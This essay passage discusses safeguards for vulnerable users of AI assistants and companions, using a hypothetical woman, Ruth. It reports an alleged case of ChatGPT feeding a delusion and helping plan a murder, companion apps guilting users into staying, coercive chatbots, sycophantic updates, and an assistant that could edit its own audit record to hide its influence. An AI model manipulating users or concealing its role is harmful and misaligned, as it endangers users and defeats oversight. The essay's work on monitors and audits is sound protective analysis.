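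A North Carolina man's lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell who needs protecting. He alleges that ChatGPT fueled his wife's delusion that he was abusive and then helped her plan to kill him (Berg, 2026, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder, but Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they dropped the case in April for insufficient evidence. An assistant can't tell from one person's messages whether an accusation is true. Doubting every wife who says she is afraid will fail Claire, but believing every accusation may strengthen a delusion.

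### Why the provider is a poor judge of its own product

Suppose Ruth's assistant detected that she was talking to it for four hours a night and had stopped calling her niece. An honest alert would disclose this to the niece, along with the fact that the company's product might be harming Ruth. It would also create evidence for a lawsuit and encourage Ruth to use the product less. The provider therefore has reasons to set a high threshold for this kind of alert.

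Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected the apps' replies to these goodbyes and tested them in a preregistered experiment. Some replies tried to make users feel guilty for leaving or curious about what they would miss. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, argue that systems designed for engagement tend to affirm what users say and keep the conversation going, and that companies often blame users for the result in their policies. They also report that some companion chatbots start behaving coercively without being prompted. Of the more than 2,300 studies they reviewed, only 12 dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls, and half of those concerned one product, Replika.

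Fear of lawsuits could also push a provider the other way, toward alerting relatives about every long conversation. In both cases, the company would be deciding what triggers an alert based on its own interests.

It can also change the assistant after Ruth has signed. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives the example of Replika, whose users found their companions cold and distant after an update in February 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed the change within days. His argument runs roughly as follows:

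1. If a company deliberately leads people to rely on something, it takes on obligations toward them.
2. AI companions lead users to expect the commitment and answerability of a personal relationship.
3. The provider can rewrite the companion from outside the relationship, where the user cannot confront it.
4. Therefore, it is wrong, unless something outweighs this, to encourage those expectations without protecting users against such changes.

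Lange extends this to personal assistants that people come to depend on over months or years. A critic could object that Ruth knows she is using a commercial product and has accepted its terms. Lange replies that the company designed the experience to keep this knowledge from governing how she feels. That reply is stronger for a companion that says it loves her than for an assistant that pays her bills. But Ruth needs only the weaker claim that she agreed to be watched by an assistant that worked in a certain way, and an update may change what it counts as "a new friend" without changing her document.

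Lange proposes independent review of updates, notice periods, and separating the company's commercial interests from its power to revise the AI. He also notes that the problem disappears if users host and control the companion themselves. Notice periods can delay fixes, and a month's wait would have kept the flattering version of ChatGPT running longer. Urgent safety fixes should go out at once, with an explanation afterwards.

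### Four ways to watch the watcher

Ruth can reduce her dependence on the provider in several ways, none of which is enough alone.

| Remedy | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor from another provider | A judge with no reason to hide the first company's faults | It may make the same mistakes, and a second company sees her messages |
| Triggers in plain rules | An update cannot quietly reinterpret "three missed calls" | Flattery and slow changes of outlook may break no rule |
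| Records that a contact can audit | Someone can check whether an alert should have gone out | An abusive contact can use them to follow her |
| A duty to report the AI's own influence | The provider cannot treat its product as an exception | The assistant may not recognize what it is doing |

A separate monitor is feasible, since Moore and colleagues labeled exported conversations with a tool they have made public. It should come from a company that sells no rival assistant, because a competitor would have a reason to exaggerate. It also needs to use a different model from the assistant's, so that the two are less likely to share errors. The monitor needs the original conversations, because a summary written by Ruth's assistant could leave out the parts that matter.

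Plain rules are the easiest place to start. Ordinary software can track how long Ruth spends in personal conversation with her assistant, as well as payments and missed calls. It cannot reliably detect whether the assistant has urged her to keep a secret from her niece, so the monitor would have to judge that.

The audit record should contain dates, hours of use, triggers and model versions, but no messages. An assistant that could edit this record could hide its own part in events, so Ruth's lawyer should hold a copy that neither the assistant nor the provider can alter. Claire's husband could learn a great deal from the hours of use alone, so the record should go to an independent person instead of automatically to the contact.

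An assistant's duty to report its own influence would matter most if someone outside the company enforced it. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Such data could show whether a provider's assistants were failing to detect their own influence on thousands of users, even if nobody could tell from Ruth's case alone.

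Ruth could combine these remedies in two clauses:

> *12. My assistant counts as a new friend. A monitor from another company will tell me and my lawyer if my assistant urges me to keep something from my niece or Walter, or if I spend more than two hours a day in personal conversation with it for two weeks.*
>
> *13. Except for urgent safety fixes, the company must give my lawyer and me thirty days' notice of any change to how it applies this document. If I do not agree, my assistant will go on checking only payments and missed calls.*

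The last sentence prevents an update from ending the arrangement. Without it, a manipulator could wait for an update and tell Ruth to reject it. The two-hour limit will sometimes flag harmless conversations, such as Ruth planning a garden. It will miss an assistant that talks to her for twenty minutes a day and, over two years, makes her a little more sure of herself and less interested in what her niece thinks.
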